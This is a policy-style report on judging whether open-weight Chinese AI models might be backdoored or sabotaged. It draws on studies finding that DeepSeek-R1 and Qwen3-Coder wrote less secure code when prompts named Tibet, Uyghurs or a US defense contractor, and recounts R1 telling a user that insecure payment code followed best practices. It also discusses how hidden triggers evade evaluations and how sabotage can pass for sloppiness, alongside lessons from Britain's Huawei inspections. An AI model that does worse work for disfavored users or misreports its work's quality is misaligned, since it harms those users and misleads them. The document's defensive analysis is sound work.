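CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), on July 23, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights. The institutes ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted, and all of them concerned cyberattacks.

In one test, ExploitBench, the model tries to build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the other test, the model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying, and it completed 17 of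 the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

These tests measure how useful Kimi K3 would be to an attacker, while an adopter wants to know how dangerous it would be to install. They are still relevant to an adopter because the simulated attack begins once the attacker has access to the network, and an agent that a company has installed already has that access. The tests don't show whether Kimi K3 is sabotaged, but they give some indication of how much damage it might do if it were. That evidence is limited because the simulated network had no defenders.

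### Nobody reported looking for triggers

The table shows which kinds of security and censorship results the published evaluations include.

| Model and date of evaluation | Hijacking | Jailbreaks or refusals | Censorship | Search for hidden triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | No | No | Yes | No |
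| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | No | Cyberattacks only | No | No |

UK AISI says its separate tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also measured skill at cyberattacks. Either government may have looked for triggers and kept the results secret, but an adopter can't base a decision on work it hasn't seen.

CAISI's automated hijacking system is the closest to a trigger search, since it keeps changing an input until the model misbehaves. But it looks for instructions that hijack the model and, like the gradient searches in ToxScreen, would probably find many of these before it found a secret trigger string.

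All these tests therefore have almost no chance of detecting a well-hidden backdoor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) acknowledged the general problem in a November report, which found that Chinese models may differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

### DeepSeek-R1 and the word "Tibet"

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes something closer to a trigger search. CrowdStrike, an American security company, wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas such as databases and cryptography. It then added phrases saying whom the code was for, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The phrases were irrelevant to the tasks, so they shouldn't have affected the code. CrowdStrike ran every task five times with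 each of 121 combinations of phrases, for a total of 30,250 answers per model. It ran the full R1 model from the published weights.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent in relative terms, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50 percent. Mentions of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, and of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, also led to significantly less secure code.

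Some of the failures were severe. For a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote payment code that contained passwords and handled customers' data insecurely, then told the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices. The request specified PHP, but the code wasn't valid PHP. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a Uyghur community website. R1 produced a working site with sign-up and an administrators' page, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The website R1 built for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

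The numbers are weaker evidence than these examples suggest. Each combination of phrases produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable ones. If the 19 percent baseline also comes from 250 answers, it represents about 48, a difference of 20. If the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3 percent of the time. With 120 combinations compared with the baseline, three or four such gaps should appear by chance, and CrowdStrike doesn't mention correcting for this. But chance doesn't explain why the significant results would involve Tibet, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. That political pattern is better evidence than the 27.2 percent figure for Tibet, which probably reflects one of the largest gaps in the data and so is likely to exaggerate the true effect.

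A second AI model judged whether the code was vulnerable. CrowdStrike checked the model's judgments against a human's scores on 85 answers and found them 91 percent accurate. That is accurate enough to compare averages, provided the model makes the same mistakes whether or not the code mentions Tibet.

CrowdStrike ran the same test on Western models but published few of the results. For the two it chose for comparison, with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters, it reported how often they wrote vulnerable code without trigger phrases in the prompt, but not how often they did so with trigger phrases. It also reported that Western models almost always wrote code for Falun Gong, while R1 refused 45 percent of the time.

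At least one attempt to reproduce the finding failed. A user of the online forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz, reported the failure as a warning to others but cautioned that the approach might be at fault. In that attempt, R1 wrote insecure code about 85 percent of the time even without trigger words, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The gap between 19 and 85 percent also shows how much such rates depend on the tasks and on who or what grades the code.

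### The 19 percent for Qwen3-Coder

In Hirundo's study of Qwen3-Coder, cyberattacks succeeded on 70 percent of the apps generated for the American contractor and 59 percent of those for the Chinese one, according to a Japanese article, *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026). The gap is 11 percentage points, which the study gives as a relative difference of 19 percent. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) repeats the 19 percent figure, which readers could easily mistake for percentage points.

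In the test Luria describes, Hirundo had the model build one kind of web service, where users log in and store a private secret. The task comes from BaxBench, a public benchmark that attacks the finished apps with ready-made exploits. This is a better measure than an AI judge's opinion because each attack either works or doesn't. The model built 190 apps for a US defense contractor, 190 for a Chinese defense contractor and 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group. Another 380 were neutral, half for a football fan club and half for no specified client.

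If all 190 apps in each group count, the 11-point gap has a margin of error of almost 10 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to about 21 points. Hirundo also used only one task and one compact version of the model, with 30 billion parameters. BaxBench's own rankings include only apps that pass a full check of their functions, but Hirundo tested every app that ran because the stricter rule would have excluded most of the model's apps.

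The comparison with a Chinese contractor controls for the mention of defense work, which appears in both prompts, but it can't show whether the model did worse for the American company or better for the Chinese one. In a smaller experiment, Hirundo added an instruction to write secure code and built 70 apps for the American contractor and 140 for neutral customers. The American contractor's apps were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than the neutral ones, which suggests the model did worse work for the American company.

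CrowdStrike ran raw weights a year before Hirundo did, although Luria claims that Hirundo was the first to prove that such a gap is in a model's weights. Hirundo's advance was to change the weights and test the model again.

Hirundo didn't test a Western model, but Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, did. In May 2026, its *What's in America's Code?* compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with four Chinese models. When the prompt said that the code was for a US government agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent. Two other Chinese models' scores rose by 20 and 5 percent, the score for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent.

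The 130 percent figure should also be treated with caution. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but the models refused so often that only 1,016 produced code to score. The study had five models, eight tasks and 27 descriptions of the customer, or 1,080 combinations before counting the two languages. Each combination therefore had less than one scored run on average, though Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times.

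Claude's 18 percent improvement for a US agency deserves more attention than it got, because it is also a difference in treatment by customer. The difference may be sensible, since government software has to meet strict standards. But an Indian ministry considering Claude has as much reason as an American contractor considering Qwen to ask how it would be treated.

### Four explanations

Deliberate sabotage would explain why people the Chinese government dislikes got worse code, but it would be clumsy sabotage. An attacker needs the victim to use the code, and payment code that isn't valid PHP won't run. The trigger would be a word that any suspicious tester would try early. The attacker would also gain little, since 59 percent of the apps Qwen3-Coder wrote for the Chinese contractor were hackable too. A careful saboteur might still want a small effect, because it looks like ordinary sloppiness.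 Booz Allen, which wants to ban Chinese models from government work, says that it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws on purpose and that it saw no model insert a backdoor.

CrowdStrike thinks a side effect of political training is more likely, since Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Researchers call this kind of spillover from narrow training emergent misalignment. R1's refusals show how strong the political training is. In its reasoning, the model would sometimes call Falun Gong a sensitive group, write a detailed plan for the code anyway, and then refuse in a single sentence. Booz Allen saw similar behavior when it gave a military task to MiniMax M2.5, another Chinese model. The model stated a rule against helping with weapons, did the task anyway, and wrote unusually buggy code. This was only one run, but it shows how a model could do a job badly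 without any plan to sabotage it.

The main problem with this explanation is Kimi K2.5. It refused politically sensitive tasks and cited Chinese law in its reasons, as a censored model would, yet its code was no worse when written for a US agency. Political training therefore can't be enough by itself to make code worse, and the details of the training must matter.

The cause could also lie in the original training data, before anyone added political rules. Models learn which kinds of text appear together, so if the examples that mention Chinese state contractors include strict security requirements and those that mention American ones don't, the model may write more careful code for the Chinese contractor. Claude's better code for a US agency could have a similar cause, with the countries reversed.

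Or any irrelevant detail in the prompt, such as a mention of Tibet in a coding task, may distract the model. This is the weakest of the four explanations. Distraction could account for some of the gap, but it doesn't explain the political pattern, because the studies included other irrelevant details too. CrowdStrike's phrases mentioned a carmaker, a drug company and a retailer, and Hirundo's included a football fan club.

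### Tests that could tell them apart

The cheapest experiment not yet run is to give Hirundo's task to several Western models, with the same customers plus some that Western developers might dislike, such as a Russian arms maker. If the Western models show gaps of 11 points in either direction, the Qwen result is a normal feature of language models. If they show no such gaps, the cause is more likely to be how Alibaba trained Qwen.

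Testers could then compare the finished model with the raw version from before post-training, if the developer has published it. A gap already present in the raw model comes from the data, while one that appears only in the finished model comes from post-training.

Researchers could test the side-effect explanation directly by training a Western open-weight model to answer political questions as a Chinese model does, using training data that contains no code. They would then ask it to write software for a Tibetan bank. If the code got worse, political training would be enough to produce the effect in at least some models, and deliberate sabotage would not be needed to explain it.

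In roughly the reverse experiment, Hirundo removed Qwen3-Coder's political alignment, and the gaps disappeared. This is the best evidence so far for a link between the two, but the study had no control, such as repeating the test after removing something unrelated like the model's knowledge of cooking. The margin of error was almost 10 points, so a gap of 11 might well shrink after any change to the weights. And if someone had deliberately tied bad code to the model's political views, removing the views might remove the bad code too.

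The types of flaws would be better evidence of intent. A distracted or hostile model should make more of its usual mistakes, and its code should also be slower, buggier and worse explained. Sabotage might instead produce one rare flaw repeatedly in otherwise excellent code, or the same hidden password in many apps. The examples CrowdStrike published look like general bad work. But a skilled saboteur could imitate that, so examining the flaws could reveal sabotage but not rule it out. Proof of intent would probably have to come from the developer's records or from someone who worked there.

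### Using a flaw, a bias or a suspicion

These studies found flaws and biases. A flaw is bad behavior that occurs at a measurable rate in ordinary use. A bias is a difference in behavior that depends on who is asking or on the subject. Either can be a reason to reject a model, whatever its cause. Sabotage would be a third kind of finding, and it requires evidence that someone intended the harm.

An adopter that finds a flaw should ask whether it matters for the job and whether the alternative is better. A company that wants an agent to read customers' emails should reject R1 because of the hijacking results, even if it's sure that everyone at DeepSeek is honest. Those results hardly matter if the model will only sort invoices, with no tools and no network connection.

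In the Qwen study, 70 percent of the American contractor's apps were hackable, but American models also write a lot of insecure code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks. They solved 83 to 95 percent of the tasks, but only 24 to 36 percent of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw the task was designed to test. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study, and the tasks were different from Hirundo's, so the two sets of figures can't be used to rank the models. They do show that an adopter has to check the code for security whichever model it chooses.

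How much a bias matters depends on the adopter. The fan club can ignore the American contractor's problem, but the contractor should plan on the 70 percent flaw rate for customers like itself, not the average. The 11-point difference is still a smaller problem than the 59 percent rate for the Chinese contractor, and the same review can catch both. The review has to include attacks on the finished software, because Booz Allen found that the flaws often got past standard security scanners.

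Leaving the customer's name out of the prompt may help a little, but an agent working in the contractor's code will probably find the name anyway, in file names or comments.

A company can also look for bias by giving the model the company's typical tasks and changing only the customer's name. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap like Hirundo's, it needs about 290 apps for each customer. Booz Allen says that most companies' acceptance tests run each prompt once, which reveals almost nothing about a difference of this size. The company should also repeat the test for each new version of the model.

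A bias should raise the suspicion of sabotage only slightly, because political training could produce the same bias in an honest developer's model. Suppose 60 percent of sabotaged Chinese models and 50 percent of other Chinese models would show the bias. Finding it would then raise the estimated chance of sabotage from 5 percent to 5.9 percent.

Good scores on flaws and biases do even less to reduce suspicion of sabotage, because a saboteur would make sure the model passed the usual tests. Kimi K2.5 performed best overall in Booz Allen's study, and no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2. These results are good reasons to prefer both models to R1 for ordinary work.

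## Britain's inspection of Huawei equipment, 2010 to 2020

The published American and British tests of Chinese AI models each covered one or a few versions at a single point in time, mostly from the outside. Britain inspected the Chinese company Huawei's phone and broadband network equipment for a decade, with the company's cooperation. Huawei gave the inspectors its source code, the human-readable instructions from which engineers produce software. The inspectors never announced that they had found a backdoor, but Britain eventually ordered Huawei's equipment removed from its 5G networks.

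### The inspection centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre. The staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it, usually for about six months. In 2017 three recruits failed the vetting and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*.

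That board had supervised the centre since 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Officials and people from the phone companies BT and Vodafone also had seats. GCHQ made the decision if the members couldn't agree, and it led the appointment of the centre's senior managers.

Huawei paid its own inspectors, which invited suspicion, so the government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with their work. The firm reported no major concerns, but it didn't judge the quality of the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed itself. The inspectors' findings are better evidence of their independence. In 2018 they reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies, according to the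 *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

The centre had 38 employees at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. The NCSC wanted it to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. The inspectors read source code, tested hardware and built copies of the phone companies' networks.

The inspectors still depended on Huawei for the code. The board learned that Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only part of the source code from its archives for the centre. Huawei sent everything again by December 2017, and the board noted that every new package contained more code than before. The phone companies could also ignore the centre. One of them installed a text-message system despite problems with its evaluation, expecting to upgrade later to a version that the centre would evaluate. By mid-2018 it had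 not upgraded.

### Was the inspected code the code in the network?

Network equipment runs binaries, files of machine instructions that a build process produces from source code. Someone could change the software during the build and leave the source code looking harmless, so the inspectors had to show that the binaries in British networks came from the code they had read. They planned to build each product from source themselves and compare the result with the version Huawei shipped. They called a match "binary equivalence".

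Huawei and the centre began with four products. By July 2018 they could rebuild one of them reliably, but no British phone company could install that version, because it depended on other software that didn't fit their networks. The centre hadn't finished checking the other three by the end of the year.

The problem was Huawei's build process. The Oversight Board described build machines that contained leftovers from earlier builds, and outdated tools that could produce different binaries from the same source. Components with identical version numbers had different contents. With this process, a mismatch is not a sign of tampering, because builds that nobody has tampered with don't match either. A malicious change would be one unexplained difference among many. The centre and the NCSC concluded that redesigning the build process from scratch would be a better use of everyone's time.

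The effect on detection power can be large. Suppose that reading the source catches 60 percent of the backdoors written into it, but half of all saboteurs would insert theirs during the build. If the inspectors have no other check, their detection power is 30 percent. A clean result then lowers the estimated probability of sabotage from 5 percent to 3.6 percent, instead of the 2.1 percent it would reach if all backdoors were written into the source.

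Even a match would have shown only that the inspectors had read the right code, not that the code was secure or that they had understood all of it.

### "Limited assurance"

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, covering 2014–15, concluded that the risks from Huawei had been "sufficiently mitigated". The board's third annual report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), used the same words. In 2018 the board offered "only limited assurance", partly because inspectors could not link Huawei's source code to its binaries. Huawei's products also contained another company's security-critical software, which would lose long-term support in 2020, often years before the products were due to retire.

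The 2019 findings were worse. The centre compared two major versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base stations, the second of which was supposed to include all the company's improvements. The first contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, across four versions, and 304 partial copies. The second had only six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

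The inspectors also checked whether programmers followed Huawei's own rules for handling memory safely. In software that processed traffic from outside the network, 9 to 22 percent of the relevant calls, depending on the type, used unsafe functions. Some source files redefined a safe function as an unsafe one, so a reviewer would see the safe name while the equipment ran the unsafe version. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

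Programmers under pressure to pass an internal check have an ordinary motive for doing this, although it looks suspicious. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor basic engineering and didn't believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the board's findings showed that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The findings couldn't support that claim, because the NCSC had given its opinion only on the defects the centre had found, and had said it couldn't be confident that the centre was reading the code that ran in British networks.

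Bad engineering also makes sabotage harder to rule out. A state that knows about an accidental flaw can exploit it without asking the company for a backdoor. If the state does want a backdoor, it can make one that looks like one more mistake among hundreds.

The board explained that "limited assurance" concerned whether the centre's work could keep supporting the management of long-term risk. The phrase was not a warning that the networks were compromised, and the board didn't think British networks were more vulnerable than a year earlier. The board could give even limited assurance only because the inspectors understood the defects fairly well, and it expected new products to be harder to manage.

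Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this a proposed budget for unspecified activities, and noted that similar promises in 2012 had brought no discernible improvement. The board's next annual report left the level of assurance unchanged, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no 'significant improvement' in Huawei's overall security practices*. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, which covers 2020, describes steady progress on individual problems, including binary equivalence, but no overall improvement in quality.

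### January 2020: where Huawei could stay

The inspections hadn't cleared Huawei, but phone companies were already building 5G networks and needed to know what they could buy. In January 2020 the government allowed them to use Huawei equipment within limits, which the NCSC (2020) set out.

The NCSC first defined a category of "high-risk vendor". The criteria included a supplier's market share, its engineering quality, its past behavior and how much its home government could influence it. They also included whether that government could carry out cyberattacks and whether its laws could force the supplier to break British law. A supplier could meet these criteria even if no one had found a backdoor in its equipment. Huawei qualified because of its large market share, its poor engineering, US sanctions, China's National Intelligence Law and the NCSC's judgment that the Chinese state was carrying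 out cyberattacks against Britain.

The NCSC then listed the places where it considered the risk unmanageable. High-risk vendors had to stay out of the network core, which checks who subscribers are and directs their traffic, and out of the systems that manage and secure a network and those that handle lawful wiretaps. Phone companies were not to put these vendors' equipment near certain sites important to national security. The NCSC also ruled it out for sensitive networks, such as those that run government operations or safety systems in critical infrastructure.

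Elsewhere, the NCSC capped equipment from high-risk vendors at 35 percent. In a 5G network, the cap applied separately to the share of traffic the equipment handled and the share of base station sites where it was installed. In full-fibre broadband, it applied to the share of homes and other premises the equipment served. No network could use more than one high-risk vendor, and that vendor needed a special risk plan overseen by the NCSC. Only Huawei had such a plan. Network operators above the cap were given three years to come down to it.

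The 35 percent cap was a compromise. More Huawei equipment meant more exposure to Huawei, but excluding the company would have left British mobile networks with only two major suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia. The NCSC's technical director, Ian Levy, said, "We've never 'trusted' Huawei". The NCSC warned that without intervention Britain would probably become "nationally dependent" on Huawei within three years, according to the Express & Star's *Huawei risk can be mitigated, cyber security experts say* (2020). It didn't explain why it set the cap at 35 percent.

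These rules addressed the risk of sabotage that the inspections couldn't rule out. A backdoor in a base station would be less damaging than one in the core, and the cap limited how much of a network could fail at once. Government communications could still travel over public networks that contained Huawei equipment, because the government secured them independently of the network.

The weakness was that phone companies could legally ignore the NCSC's advice. The UK government acknowledged this when it made the case for new powers in *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020*.

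### July 2020: losing the ability to inspect

On May 15, 2020, the US government tightened its sanctions on Huawei. Chipmakers anywhere in the world now needed a US license to make Huawei-designed chips using American technology, which nearly all advanced chipmaking relied on.

According to the NCSC, Huawei could switch to generic chips and redesign its products around them, or it could try to develop design tools and factories free of American technology, which would normally take decades. Either way, Britain would receive different products from the ones the centre had spent years studying. The inspectors would also have to examine any new tools Huawei built, and the centre couldn't recruit enough specialists for the extra work.

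The sanctions also threatened the centre. It belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the US sanctions list, so Huawei might not be allowed to send it the affected equipment or designs. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company later that year to keep it running.

On July 14 the NCSC said that it could no longer offer sufficient assurance for new 5G equipment affected by the sanctions, because the products would change in ways the inspectors might not be able to follow. It didn't claim to have found a backdoor. The US government had also been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei, so politics may have contributed to the decision, but the technical argument is sound either way.

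The NCSC distinguished between kinds of Huawei equipment. Its risk plan still covered equipment already in British networks. The NCSC hoped the plan could also keep covering new fibre broadband equipment for a short period, because Nokia was the only other major supplier and depending on one company seemed more dangerous than keeping Huawei. The NCSC argued against removing all Huawei equipment quickly, because replacing so much of the national network in a hurry would create far greater risks than leaving it in place.

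The government told phone companies to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. In October 2022 it made the timetable legally binding, postponing some of the earlier dates but keeping the 2027 deadline. It is less certain whether that deadline still applies in late 2026.

### What removal costs

In 2012 the US House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, was a threat to American networks. The House Homeland Security Committee, drawing a parallel with Chinese AI, recounts that small and rural phone companies kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and that Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to "rip and replace" it. Congress provided only $1.9 billion in 2020 and didn't cover the rest until December 2024.

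The British government estimated in July 2020 that its decisions on Huawei that year would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. GSMA Intelligence estimates that removing Chinese telecoms equipment across the European Union could cost up to $46 billion, about three times the European Commission's figure (Huang, 2026, *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official*). GSMA Intelligence is the research arm of the mobile industry's trade association, whose members would have to replace the equipment, so it has a reason to prefer high estimates.

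These figures show that a foreign product can become expensive even without sabotage, because a government may order its removal. They cover different networks, so they aren't evidence of which country handled the problem better. An adopter of a Chinese AI model should include the cost of a forced replacement in its calculation. Suppose the payment company from the earlier example estimates a 10 percent chance each year that it will have to replace the model, at a cost of $1 million. The expected cost is $100,000 a year, twice the expected loss from sabotage when $50 million is at stake.

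### Weights can be frozen but not read

The Banbury inspectors had trouble confirming that the software they tested was the software in use. An adopter of open weights avoids this problem because it has the exact file that will run. It can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and confirm at any time that the model in use is the one the auditors tested. If a cloud company runs the model, the adopter has to ask for the same proof, because the company may be using a compressed version or a different release.

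The adopter can also keep a downloaded model file unchanged for years. Huawei's customers couldn't leave their equipment unchanged, because it needed repairs and security updates from Huawei. New sanctions on a Chinese AI company wouldn't alter a model already downloaded.

But a frozen model keeps its flaws. A company that still runs the original DeepSeek R1 has an agent that is easy to hijack, however much DeepSeek has improved its models since. Most adopters will want a better model within months, and they will need a new audit for it. The Oversight Board wouldn't accept one good version of a Huawei product as evidence about the next version, and an adopter has even less reason to accept an audit of one model as evidence about a retrained one.

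Model weights are much harder to read than Huawei's source code was. The Banbury inspectors could read the code, so they found the lines that replaced safe functions with unsafe ones without having to guess which input would make the equipment misbehave. Nobody can yet read billions of weights this way, so an open-weight model is more like a binary without its source. The closest equivalent to source code is the training data and code, which developers rarely release. Even if they did, retraining a large model would be very expensive and probably wouldn't produce identical weights.

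Huawei also had a reason to cooperate. It wanted British contracts, so it paid for the centre, answered the inspectors' questions and sent its code again when they complained. A developer that gives its weights away may not even know who its users are. But thousands of researchers can examine open weights and publish what they find, while only a few dozen cleared specialists could examine Huawei's code. Having more researchers helps to find flaws that show up in ordinary tests, but it helps much less to find a secret trigger.

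Excluding Huawei from the core of the network is the British limit that is easiest to apply to AI. An adopter can keep a model away from passwords, payment systems and other critical functions without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

The 35 percent cap is harder to apply to AI models. Base stations serve separate areas, so if Huawei's third of a network failed, the rest could keep working. Code from an AI model becomes part of shared software, where a single flaw can expose the whole system even if other models wrote most of it. It would make more sense to cap a model's share of use across an economy, to stop one backdoor from affecting thousands of companies at once. But a regulator would have to know who uses which model, and the House Homeland Security Committee points out that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where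 it came from.

Removing a model could cost less than removing Huawei equipment did, since replacing a model requires no work on masts. The committee still expects removal to take months in some cases. An adopter can shorten that time by recording every system that uses the model and keeping a tested replacement ready.

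## How US agencies accept security risk, and what that means for an unverifiable model

Britain made a single decision about Huawei for the whole country. In the US government, each agency normally makes such decisions itself, and a senior official must sign an authority to operate (ATO), which NIST calls an authorization to operate, for every computer system before staff may use it. By signing, the official formally accepts whatever risk remains, including the risk to other organizations and to the country, but does not certify that the system is secure.

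US agencies have to accept some security risk to run any system, so their process for accepting it seems to suit a foreign model that has passed an audit. But the process can handle only some uses of such a model, and the systems and data the model can access matter more than how well it did in the audit.

### The six steps

The process comes from NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), also known as SP 800-37. A circular from the White House budget office requires agencies to follow it. NIST (2024) advises agencies to begin with some preparation, such as deciding who has which role and how much risk the agency will tolerate. Six steps follow:

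1. The agency categorizes the system as low, moderate or high impact, depending on how much harm a failure could do. A system with several parts gets the rating of its most sensitive part.
2. It selects controls, such as access restrictions and activity logs, from a NIST catalog.
3. Engineers implement the controls and document them.
4. Assessors test whether the controls are correct and effective.
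5. A senior official authorizes the system or refuses to.
6. The agency monitors the controls and watches for changes that affect the risk.

With a self-hosted model, the system includes the weights, the servers, the software that runs the model, and any data and tools the agency connects to it. The official approves the system as a whole, so the same weights can deserve approval in one system but not in another.

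In the fourth step, assessors can confirm that a firewall blocks outgoing connections and that the logs record every request. These tests cover the safeguards around the model, so a system can pass all of them with a backdoored model inside it. An audit of the weights is extra work that the agency has to request.

### Who signs, and what the official can decide

The person who signs is the authorizing official, a senior executive with the power to take responsibility for the system. According to NIST (2021), the official can leave most of the preparatory work to a representative but can't delegate the decision. The system's owner can't be the authorizing official, because the same person would then be requesting and granting approval.

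The system owner puts together an authorization package. It contains security and privacy plans, which describe the controls, assessment reports, which give the test results, and a plan of action and milestones, which lists the remaining weaknesses and when the agency will fix them. An executive summary usually comes first. If the system handles personal information, the agency's senior privacy official reviews the package before anyone signs.

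An authorization normally has an end date and conditions the owner must follow, so NIST doesn't sharply distinguish full authorizations from conditional ones. Some agencies do, notably the Defense Department, which has a separate category, authorization with conditions, for systems that still have serious weaknesses to fix. NIST doesn't allow "interim" authorizations, but an official can approve a short test in the real environment while engineers are still adding controls.

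If the official denies authorization, a new system can't start, and a system already in operation must stop all activity. The owner can fix the problems and apply again. The official can also withdraw an earlier authorization if the risk has grown, the owner has broken the conditions, or the system violates a policy or directive. An official can't accept a risk that a higher authority has forbidden, so the order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies overrides any local approval.

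Agencies with strong automated monitoring can replace the end date with regular reviews, which NIST calls ongoing authorization. A fixed end date is better for an unverifiable model. Automated monitoring can show that the firewall still works, but it provides almost no new evidence about what the weights might do when someone uses the trigger.

### Rating a risk with no history

Agencies use NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, Revision 1, 2012) to judge how serious a risk is. Assessors rate the likelihood of harm and its impact, each on a five-level scale, then look up the risk level in a grid. The table shows two of the grid's five impact levels.

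| Likelihood of harm | Risk if the impact is low | Risk if the impact is very high |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Very low | Low |
| Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | High |
| High | Low | Very high |
| Very high | Low | Very high |

For equipment failures and honest mistakes, assessors can estimate the likelihood from past incidents. They can't do this for state backdoors in open-weight models, because nobody has publicly proved that one exists. For hostile acts in general, assessors following the guide consider the attacker's capability and intent, and whether it is targeting their organization in particular. A large Chinese AI developer certainly has the capability. Its intent and targets are unknown, so one competent assessor could rate the likelihood as very low and another as high.

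Assessors' disagreement about likelihood hardly matters when the impact is low, because the risk is low or very low either way. But when the impact is very high, the risk on the grid could be anything from low to very high, depending entirely on their guess about likelihood.

The levels are also very broad. The guide offers scores out of 100 as an alternative, and "very low" covers 0 to 4. If assessors treat those scores as percentages, the 2.1 percent chance of a backdoor that remained after the payment company's audit counts as "very low", and so does a chance of one in a million. Even a catastrophe would then rate as a low risk, so an official could follow the grid correctly and still approve a dangerous system.

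NIST's supply-chain guidance, SP 800-161 (revised in 2022 and updated in 2024), calls for agencies to assess where a component came from, who could have tampered with it, how critical it is, and whether a foreign government has influence over the supplier. An official can therefore take China's National Intelligence Law into account even if no test has found anything wrong with the model. But many of the remedies depend on a relationship with the supplier. An agency can write security requirements into a contract, inspect the supplier's practices and demand notice of incidents. A developer that only posts its weights online has no contract with the agency and no obligation to meet such demands.

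TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* describes a similar effort, led by the National Security Agency, that divides the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. An agency that self-hosts can choose its own hardware, infrastructure and most of its software and check them in the usual ways, which leaves the training data and the model as the remaining risks.

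NIST lists four choices for an agency that can't trust an outside provider enough. The agency can add compensating controls, which are safeguards that make up for an unfixed weakness. It can also accept more risk, find a more trustworthy provider, or do without the service.

### CISA's advice on models without training data

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies defend their networks, addressed open AI models in a July 30, 2026 guide for federal agencies, *Open Source Software: Security Principles and Practices*. The guide resulted from an executive order that President Biden signed and President Trump amended. Because the guide is advice, an official could approve a system that doesn't follow it.

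Most of the guide is about ordinary open source software, whose source code anyone can read, change and share. CISA considers it no more or less risky than other software, and sees one clear advantage in agencies being able to check the code themselves instead of trusting a vendor.

Most open AI models don't have that advantage. According to the guide, as quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*, open source licenses for AI software "do not require the level of transparency needed to ...". Without the training data and details of the training process, an agency may be unable to establish a model's provenance or fully judge whether someone manipulated it.

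CISA therefore wants agencies to check, before they deploy a model, whether they can see enough of how the developer made it. If they can't, they should treat it as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and apply stricter risk management, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies* (Jamison, 2026) explains that an agency shouldn't class an AI system as open source for risk purposes until it has verified that key components, including the training data, are transparent.

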